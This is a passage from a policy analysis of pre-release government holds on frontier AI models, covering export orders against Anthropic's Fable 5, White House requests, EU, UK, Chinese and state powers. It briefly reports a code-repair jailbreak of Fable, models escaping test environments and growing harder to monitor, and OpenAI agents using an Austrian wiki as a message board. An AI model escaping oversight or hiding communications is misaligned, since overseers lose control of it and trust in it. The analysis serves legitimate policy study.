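Those rivals include developers of open-weight models. Most of the leading ones are Chinese, and an American hold might not reach them. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of about four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on simulated attacks against whole networks. In October, Epoch AI put the gap on its cyber index at six to seven months.

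The table shows how much of the lead each hold would take up.

| Length of hold | Share of a four-month lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25% | 14% |
| 60 days | 49% | 28% |
| 90 days | 74% | 42% |

These shares apply to models on general release. With a four-month lead, a 90-day hold would leave customers about one month to use an American model before an open equivalent appeared. The developer would have the model throughout, and so might government testers and vetted defenders. The technical lead would shrink much less than the commercial one, unless the hold also slowed work on the next model. Open-weight developers may also train on released models' answers, a method called distillation. A hold would delay that too, so the commercial lead might shrink by less than the table suggests.

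The lag also limits how long a hold can be useful. Once an open model with the same abilities is available, attackers can use it without safeguards, so continuing to hold the American model would deny it to defenders and do little to hinder attackers. That point comes after four to seven months, according to the cyber estimates. The timing for biology is unknown, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

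If every model is held for 30 days before release, the tenth still comes out only 30 days late. Delays could accumulate under Amodei's separate proposal that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Two 60-day waits in a year would equal Epoch's four-month lag if the company made no other progress during them. It would surely make some, so the actual delay would be shorter. Still, that proposal is a greater concern for the lead than a hold on release.

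### One company or all of them

An order against one company, like the one that suspended Claude Fable 5 in June, gives its rivals an advantage. A rival could easily launch during a 30-day hold and win customers who would otherwise have chosen the held model. The held company gets no compensation for the wait and has reason to suspect favouritism.

A hold on every American developer would leave their competitive positions relative to one another roughly unchanged, but each could still lose some business to foreign developers, especially among customers who care most about price. In June, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost about $0.87 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-5.5, according to R&D World. Customers who pay over thirty times as much presumably do so for better quality, and a hold would temporarily narrow that difference in quality.

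Foreign developers sometimes wait too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. The delay was voluntary and about half as long as a 30-day hold, and it ended with weights that anyone could download and modify. Still, it suggests that American companies would not be the only ones to delay releases.

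### The argument over China

Opponents of a hold fear that it would give up a narrow American lead over China. David Sacks made this argument against an approval agency, and Trump cited the lead as a reason for calling off the May order. UK AISI's figures lend the argument some support. They put the open-weight lag on cyber tasks at six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. If the lag has since fallen to four to seven months, a delay that was acceptable then may now be too long.

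Other measurements are more reassuring. Epoch AI put the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so on that measure the lead has not shrunk. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. A single benchmark can make the gap look smaller than it is. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws on the CyberGym test, but Epoch's broader cyber index places it half a year behind. None of these figures covers models that Chinese or American laboratories have not released.

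Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he shares the concern about China. But he can consistently support a release hold, because it lets companies continue building new models, which a pause would stop. He also wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while it seeks cooperation with China on safety.

According to thezvi's summary, Amodei argues that America has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three legislative measures, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Chip controls could protect the lead by limiting the computing power available to Chinese developers for training and running large models. thezvi thinks the lead is even larger than Amodei believes, and doubts that China would push the frontier forward quickly if American companies slowed down.

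Controls on advanced chips may preserve some lead, but nobody has shown how many days, so the lead cannot simply be weighed against the delay from a hold. The controls were already in force while the gap that UK AISI measured narrowed. It might have narrowed faster without them, but they have not guaranteed a fixed lead. Given this uncertainty, a 30-day hold is easier to justify than a 90-day one.

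Protecting a model's weights matters at least as much to the American lead as releasing the model quickly. A rival that stole the weights during a 90-day hold could have the model within hours, before customers did, and a longer hold would give thieves more time to try. A hold would therefore hurt the American lead if the developer's security were weak, so officials who order one would have good reason to check that security on the first day.

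## What the United States government can already do

Congress has not given any agency the power to hold back an AI model until it passes a safety test. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export law to stop a model that Anthropic had already released. Later that month, OpenAI limited a launch at the request of White House officials.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. Mythos 5, which went to a smaller group, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, according to a law firm's account in the National Law Review. American officials helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, alongside UK AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the testers spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found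 none.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get an export licence before sharing either model with any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The requirement covered some of Anthropic's own employees in the United States.

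CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. In principle, Americans could have kept using both models. But Anthropic could not reliably screen its users by nationality, according to Tech Policy Press's *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone by midnight. Its other models stayed available.

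The administration said it feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Those requests probably came before the letter, in which case officials turned to a binding order only after persuasion had failed.

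Officials gave few details in public, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave none about the security concern. An export lawyer makes a fuller case for the government in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking help, the cautious course was to cut off access first and settle the technical argument later.

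Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial. As the company understood it, someone had asked Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In a demonstration, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It added that no developer can yet block every narrow jailbreak, so recalling a model over one would "essentially halt" new launches by every frontier developer.

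Anthropic's account is more detailed, but it comes from the company that wanted its model back on sale. Officials may have had evidence they could not publish. Requests to fix code are also hard to police, because a defender and an attacker both have to find the flaw first. Still, if Anthropic described the technique correctly, the order removed very little uplift, since an attacker could have sent the same request to GPT-5.5.

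On 17 June, David Sacks and Anthropic argued publicly over the vulnerability, according to a timeline by Tech Jack Solutions. The next day, House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick about the legal authority for the order and the criteria for restoring access.

In the last full week of June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Under the letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share Mythos 5 with the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

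Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic, for its part, announced that it would:

- give federal authorities its frontier models before release, so that they could look for weaknesses;
- assign research teams to the government's security concerns;
- work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, and on a shared plan for responding to one.

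Bove does not make clear which of these promises officials demanded and which Anthropic volunteered. The promises mostly concern future models. Fable came back after negotiations, and neither side announced any test that the model had failed in June and passed in July.

### How an export law can stop a launch

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the rules, which cover software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods.

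Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explains two features of these rules that made the June order possible. The first is the "deemed export". If a company in California releases controlled technology to a French engineer at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to France. The second is the "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new regulation.

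Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, another legal publication. But it had apparently never used export controls against a particular frontier model before.

Lawyers disagree about whether the rules go that far. Before the text of the order was public, Just Security wrote that Commerce was probably relying on its power over activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The letter instead cited a section on interim controls for "emerging and foundational technologies", so officials did not have to connect Fable to a weapon.

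An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises a more basic objection. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology to a foreigner, but someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer and does not receive the model or learn how it works. Commerce could have argued that some answers contain controlled technology, but its letter named the models themselves and did not identify any such answers. The bureau has also said that merely being able to access controlled technology does not count as a release.

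Commerce could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items. The Biden administration did this in January 2025 for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Lawfare calls the legal basis for the June order "at least facially plausible", a limited endorsement that seems fair. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, and no court is known to have ruled on them.

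R Street, a think tank that favours limited regulation, argues that export controls work only where officials can watch a physical chokepoint, such as a port or a warehouse. That is right about files that people can copy, but a hosted model has a chokepoint because every request passes through computers that the developer runs or rents. Anthropic cut off all its users within a few hours. The order also affected companies that had built Fable into their own products, because a sales tool or coding assistant could break the rule by passing a foreign employee's question to the model.

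### Why an export order is a poor substitute for a test

An export order can keep a model from the public, but it doesn't define what would make the model safe enough to release. The June letter neither specified how resistant to jailbreaks Fable had to be nor referred the question to CAISI, although CAISI is in the same department as the export bureau. Officials acted on a suspected weakness in the safeguards, not on a High rating or its equivalent, three days after a launch that government testers had helped to prepare.

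The Commerce Department could make an export licence conditional on a test. A future secretary could let a developer serve foreign customers only after CAISI has examined the model and found its safeguards adequate. That would come fairly close to a government hold that lifts when the model passes a test. But the secretary would choose the criteria for each company, and a rival with a similar model might face different ones or none.

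The order had no end date either. Under its rules, Commerce aims to settle a licence application, or send it to the president, within 90 days, but the licence requirement lasts until officials withdraw it. Courts offer only limited help because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that companies normally use to challenge arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers under the 2018 act, but those cases are harder to win.

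Nationality also poorly predicts who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the June letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable but barred a British hospital's security team. The order worked as a general hold only because Anthropic had no system for checking. Companies now have a reason to build one, since a developer that could check nationality could legally serve every American on the first day.

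The government has little power over open-weight models. Export rules generally do not apply to software and technology that are already freely available to anyone, and an American licence requirement would have little effect on a laboratory in China. Officials could send a letter to an American developer before it published a model's weights, but that would raise the most serious constitutional problem.

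### What the White House has asked for

On 24 June, while Fable was still offline, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff about the government's request concerning GPT-5.6. He said the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". Stan reports that the request grew out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

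OpenAI agreed, and announced on 26 June that it would limit its new models to trusted partners. If Politico's account is right, OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product for refusing a similar request, so it could have had export controls in mind even if officials never mentioned them. But OpenAI had restricted access to powerful cyber tools before, so its agreement doesn't prove that it gave in to a threat.

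Three weeks later, the administration seemed to be making the practice permanent. CNBC's story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that the White House was deciding which organisations could use the latest models. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for working with private companies to find and fix software flaws. One of the sources said that future restricted releases would need explicit government approval for each partner. Such a rule would have given the government control over the choice of partners, which Anthropic had made itself for Project Glasswing and OpenAI for Daybreak.

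A White House official denied that the government approves releases, telling CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That statement was hard to reconcile with the two interventions in June, but it was consistent with that month's executive order, which creates no licensing requirement.

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had made sure that American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

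There is a sensible argument for letting the American government test first, since officials will want to repair any government networks a model can break into before anyone else has it, even an ally. But the request delays a safety check by the British testers, who publish their results, and doesn't delay the release itself. If a company waited for the American review but kept its launch date, the British testers would have less time with the model before its release.

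The request did not end British testing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested the model and published the results on 1 December. The results came out two weeks after the model's release, and it is unclear whether the institute had access before the release.

### Whether developers already need approval

Some observers think these requests have become a licensing system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a newsletter published on 4 December, that a Senate bill requiring approval before the release of an advanced model would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. They make the point in passing and give no evidence for it. If they are right, the dispute over a mandatory hold is largely about whether to formalise current practice.

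The releases since the end of September are the best test of the claim.

| Model | Release | Publicly known reason for any delay or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted users from 30 September, paying customers about two weeks later | Google was still testing it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | It did badly in OpenAI's own safety tests |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November, vetted customers only | OpenAI restricted it because of its hacking ability |
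| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By 19 November | None |

Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* gives the dates for Argon, and the commentator Zvi mentions the arrival of Fable 5.2 in *AI #195*. No company or official has said publicly that any of these models had to wait for the government's permission. Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced on 30 November, was also the company's own decision.

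GPT-6.2 Astra is the most telling case because it would have been an obvious candidate if officials were refusing or visibly delaying dangerous models. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's ratings of Critical in cyber, High in biology and chemistry, and High in AI self-improvement, a first for a model that OpenAI has released to outsiders. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) attributes the gap since the previous version only to OpenAI's wish for stronger safeguards.

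However, the same releases would have looked the same from outside if officials had privately approved each one. This is difficult to check because the White House's cyber office withheld all 30 of its records on the testing framework in a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, citing national security among other grounds, as Reed (2026) reports in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*. In July, before officials had finished the framework, Hess (2026) asked in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* whether it would really be voluntary.

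Hashim and colleagues' account is fairly accurate for June and July, when the government barred one model and asked to approve another's customers. The evidence from the autumn doesn't support as strong a claim. The leading companies show officials their models before launch, and they know from June what might happen if officials object. That gives the White House great influence over a release, but no one has shown that a developer needs its approval to proceed. A licensing law would therefore change more than the newsletter implies, because it would require developers to wait for a decision and officials to make one.

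### Other federal powers

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. This power helps the government get more of a product or get it sooner, but a hold is meant to keep a product off the market. The president can also control the general distribution of a material, but only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence. It would be odd to call a model scarce when its developer could serve it to millions of people the next day.

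The Defense Production Act is more useful for getting information than for stopping a release. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but another president could issue a similar one as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant parts of the act. An official who received a worrying report would still need some other power to stop the release.

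The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. The transactions must involve a foreign interest, and an American company's sales to American customers usually don't. The act also exempts "informational materials", which federal judges cited in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. An emergency order might cut off a model's foreign users, but the Commerce Department can already do that by letter.

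The Commerce Department has separate rules that let it ban information technology from countries it regards as adversaries. In 2024, it used them to stop sales of antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. It could try to ban a Chinese developer's hosted service the same way, though it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

The government can also use its purchasing power, for instance by refusing to buy models that CAISI has not tested. A company with large federal contracts would probably cooperate, but it could still sell an untested model to everyone else.

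The Pentagon tried a harsher form of this pressure when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Bove reports that it did so because Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Congress created the designation to keep suppliers out of sensitive military systems if an adversary might sabotage their products, and it does not bar a company from selling to the public. Lawfare calls its use against Anthropic "legally dubious". But even a designation that a court later blocks can frighten other customers and investors. In June, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and Bove thinks open hostility with the administration could have hindered the listing.

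The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has begun to investigate several AI companies. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the commission to demand documents and testimony from executives. If a developer promised in its safety framework to test a model and then did not, the commission could treat the promise as deceptive. The threat of enforcement might make companies more honest about their ratings. But the commission usually acts after customers have the product, and a company that made few promises would face little risk of enforcement. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that shut out competitors.

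None of these laws gives officials a general power to test a model and block its release based on the result. The president cannot create that power alone. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. A president who ordered every developer to wait for approval would face the same objection.

### Constitutional limits

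Congress could pass a law to create such a power, but the First Amendment would limit it. In the most relevant precedent, the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein in the 1990s that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999, a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that source code can be speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, so it is not binding, and the government then relaxed its rules. In 2000, another appeals court also held, in Junger v. Daley, that the First Amendment protects source code.

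Courts have also distinguished what code does from what it expresses. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online. The court reasoned that the government could restrict the program's function even if this incidentally restricted speech.

The Supreme Court has not decided how the First Amendment applies to AI models. A court might treat model weights as almost purely functional, because nobody reads billions of weights the way programmers read source code, to learn from it and argue about it. But researchers do publish and study weights, and a ban on publishing a file looks much more like censorship than a rule about a commercial service does. A hold on an open-weight model is therefore probably the hardest to defend in court, even though it is the easiest to justify on safety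 grounds because nobody can undo the release. A hold on a hosted model is closer to ordinary product regulation.

If a court did treat a release as speech, a hold would be a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are very reluctant to allow this. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said that publication would harm national security. In 1979, a judge temporarily blocked a magazine, The Progressive, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen is closer to the Progressive case, and a hold on it could run into the same problem, because a rival's open model might make the order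 pointless.

The procedure matters too. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), which concerned a state film board, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly and must itself go to court to keep a film off the screen. The June letter to Anthropic set no deadline and left it to the company to seek court review. If the Freedman standards applied, the letter would almost certainly have failed them. A statute with a short time limit, published criteria and fast court review would have a much better chance of meeting them.

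Courts often defer to Congress on national security. In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The ruling offers only limited support for a hold imposed on an American company by a cabinet secretary's letter, because TikTok had a foreign owner and Congress had passed a specific law after lengthy debate.

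Government requests also raise a constitutional question. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not threaten them to suppress speech. A developer might therefore win in court if it could prove that a request for a delay came with a threat, again provided that the judges saw its release as speech. But it would have to sue officials who can cut off its foreign customers with a letter, and OpenAI chose to comply with the request over GPT-5.6.

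## Powers in the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and the American states

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the European Union's executive, has had the legal power to inspect the most capable AI models and make companies withdraw them from the European market. Congress has never given an American agency this power. China's internet regulator can keep a chatbot from the public until it passes a test, though the test mostly covers what the chatbot will say. Britain relies on developers' consent, and the American states rely on fines.

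Whether any of these powers amounts to a government hold depends on whether officials can get access to a model before release, whether they can forbid the release, what they must find before doing so, and whether the developer's own rating counts.

### What the European Union asks of developers

The AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could do serious harm across the EU. The act presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, a figure that Anthropic's legislative framework also uses. The Commission can add other models. A High or low rating therefore doesn't determine whether a model falls under these duties.

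Developers of such models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

Most leading developers follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must meet the same legal duties in another way and can expect more questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

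Every signatory must examine the risk that its model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as the risks of loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company sets its own risk tiers, describes the safeguards each tier requires, and decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. It must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the European market. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

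The EU code's procedure is close to OpenAI's own for a High-rated model, except that a regulator sees the documents. A signatory must finalize its safety framework at least two weeks before launch and show the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must also send the office a report on the model before launch, according to the law firm BCLP. But the code does not require the company to wait for a reply before launching.

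CSET, the Georgetown research centre, judged that the code went far beyond industry practice at the time. But the code relies on what companies declare about themselves, a weakness that several European campaign groups criticised in an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and the computing power used in training.

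### What the Commission can order

The European Commission's powers grow stronger in steps. The table follows the text of the act's Articles 91, 92 and 93, and of Article 101 on fines.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | A stated legal basis and purpose |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate |
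| 93 | Request stronger safeguards | A "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation |
| 93 | Request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A judgement that this is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A breach of the act, or a refusal to cooperate |

The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request under Article 93. Officials may negotiate with the company before making a request. If the company offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

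European Commission officials can demand far deeper access than CAISI can require. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and this access may match or exceed that of the company's own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the test. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts between the expert and the developer over at least the previous 12 months. This should help to avoid the problem that American aviation regulators had with inspectors who answered to Boeing.

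### Before a model is on the market

The European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act are much weaker before a model's launch. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release, but Articles 91 to 93 do not say so, and other parts of the act suggest the opposite. One recital, an explanatory note at the start of the law, says that developers' obligations apply once a model is on the market. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company is still using only for research, development or prototyping. The Commission's guidance treats a model as placed on the market when the company first makes it available.

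The strongest argument for an earlier power comes from the July regulation, which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". To do so, officials must identify a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and must find, at first sight, that the company has broken the AI Act.

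That second condition is hard to meet before launch, because a company can't easily breach duties that have not yet begun. It might, however, have breached an earlier duty, such as notifying the Commission when a model reaches the computing threshold. A company could also argue that a regulation about evaluations and fines cannot create a new power to keep products off the market. No court is known to have ruled on this.

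The interim power looks more useful during a restricted release. If a developer gives a model to a few vetted European customers, it has probably placed the model on the market, and the Commission could then try to stop general release. But the developer could avoid this by limiting the restricted release to American customers.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the act covers a model that only the developer's staff use. He finds it plausible that it does once the company builds the model into a working internal system, because the act treats a model as on the market once it is part of a system that has been put into service. The main obstacles to this reading are the act's exemptions for research and for purely internal processes. If Pistillo is right, the Commission could inspect some models before their public release, though perhaps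 not a prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

A High rating does not breach the act, even after launch. A developer complies if it rates its model honestly, documents the risks and installs adequate safeguards. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has suggested a stricter standard that is not in the act. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her view that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Taken literally, this would come close to banning models based on their developers' own ratings, and it would give developers a strong reason to rate their models lower.

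### How far the Commission has gone

Before August, the Commission depended on AI companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In the spring, it tried for weeks to get access to Anthropic's Mythos without success, while OpenAI agreed to share a cyber version of GPT-5.5, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the new powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it, IAPP reported. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe.

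By 10 September, ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI had begun rolling out Astra a week earlier. Anthropic's offer of access predated the new powers, so ENISA seems to have gained it more through negotiation than by formal demand.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Others, including some of the most advanced developers, had to explain how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release.

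On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

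One of those cases involved a wiki in Graz, Austria, which OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when. The company's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly. The code's reporting deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to BCLP. If a regulator learns of incidents late, it will struggle to use an emergency power in time.

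Regnier warned on 11 September that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. By early December, the Commission had not publicly ordered a formal evaluation, restricted or recalled a model, or fined a developer under these powers. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and Virkkunen says information requests always come first. In their open letter, the campaigners urge the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

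Staffing may limit how quickly the European Commission can act. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030. Formal cases also move slowly. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give a company at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, almost half the 49-day median gap between a leading laboratory's releases.

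### The United Kingdom

UK AISI tests models only by agreement with developers and cannot order them to fix the problems it finds. Developers have usually shown it their models before release, but they can stop doing so. In September, after a White House request, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned to withhold Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from UK AISI. They launched the models on 22 September. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

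The UK government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful models. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have introduced a bill that would let UK AISI compel a test or block a release. Lord Holmes introduced his own bill in the House of Lords in March 2025 to create an AI regulator, but such bills seldom pass without the government's support.

A British law would apply directly to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. It would affect OpenAI and Anthropic mainly through their British staff and customers.

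### China

China comes closest to requiring permission before release. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The provider of any such service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers general-purpose chatbots.

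The provider first applies to the regulator's provincial office with its assessment and supporting documents. Officials can test the service themselves and send it back for changes, and companies generally wait until the filing is complete before launching publicly. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed filing. The regulator can also order a provider to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

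China's tests are mainly about content. A technical document that the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Models must refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that they ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of sampled harmless ones.

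The same document tells companies to pay attention to the risk that models could write malicious software or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no separate pass mark for those abilities. A refusal test reveals little about what a model could do once someone bypasses its safeguards. A model could therefore pass while giving an attacker as much help as one that OpenAI would rate High, and the developer's own rating has no formal role.

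The measures also exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China, and were written for services rather than files that anyone can download. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 was voluntary. China has shown that a government can make hundreds of AI services wait for approval, but its system provides little evidence of how well a test for dangerous capabilities would work.

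### California, New York and Illinois

The American states instead require large developers to publish safety frameworks and penalise those that do not follow them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on this approach in several states' laws and bills. The American Enterprise Institute's October 2026 report *Regulating the Frontier* also compares the state laws.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). Its main duties apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish a framework and comply with it, report critical safety incidents, and publish a summary of their risk assessment by the time they release a new model. The law also covers internal use, while it is unclear whether the EU's act does.

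California's law targets catastrophic risk, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The definition covers expert-level help from a model with biological weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that helped a skilled hacker at every step could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold for cyber but fall outside this part of the definition.

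The developer's own rating matters more under SB 53 than in the other systems because it determines which of the developer's promises apply. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework bars deployment when the remaining risk is unacceptable. If OpenAI reached that conclusion about a model and released it anyway, California's attorney general could sue. But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, and it can change the framework.

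The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a dishonestly low rating could be a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and a smaller share for the leading developers. In the invented example used earlier to compare the costs of grading high and low, an honest High rating became the cheaper choice only when the penalty reached $150 million.

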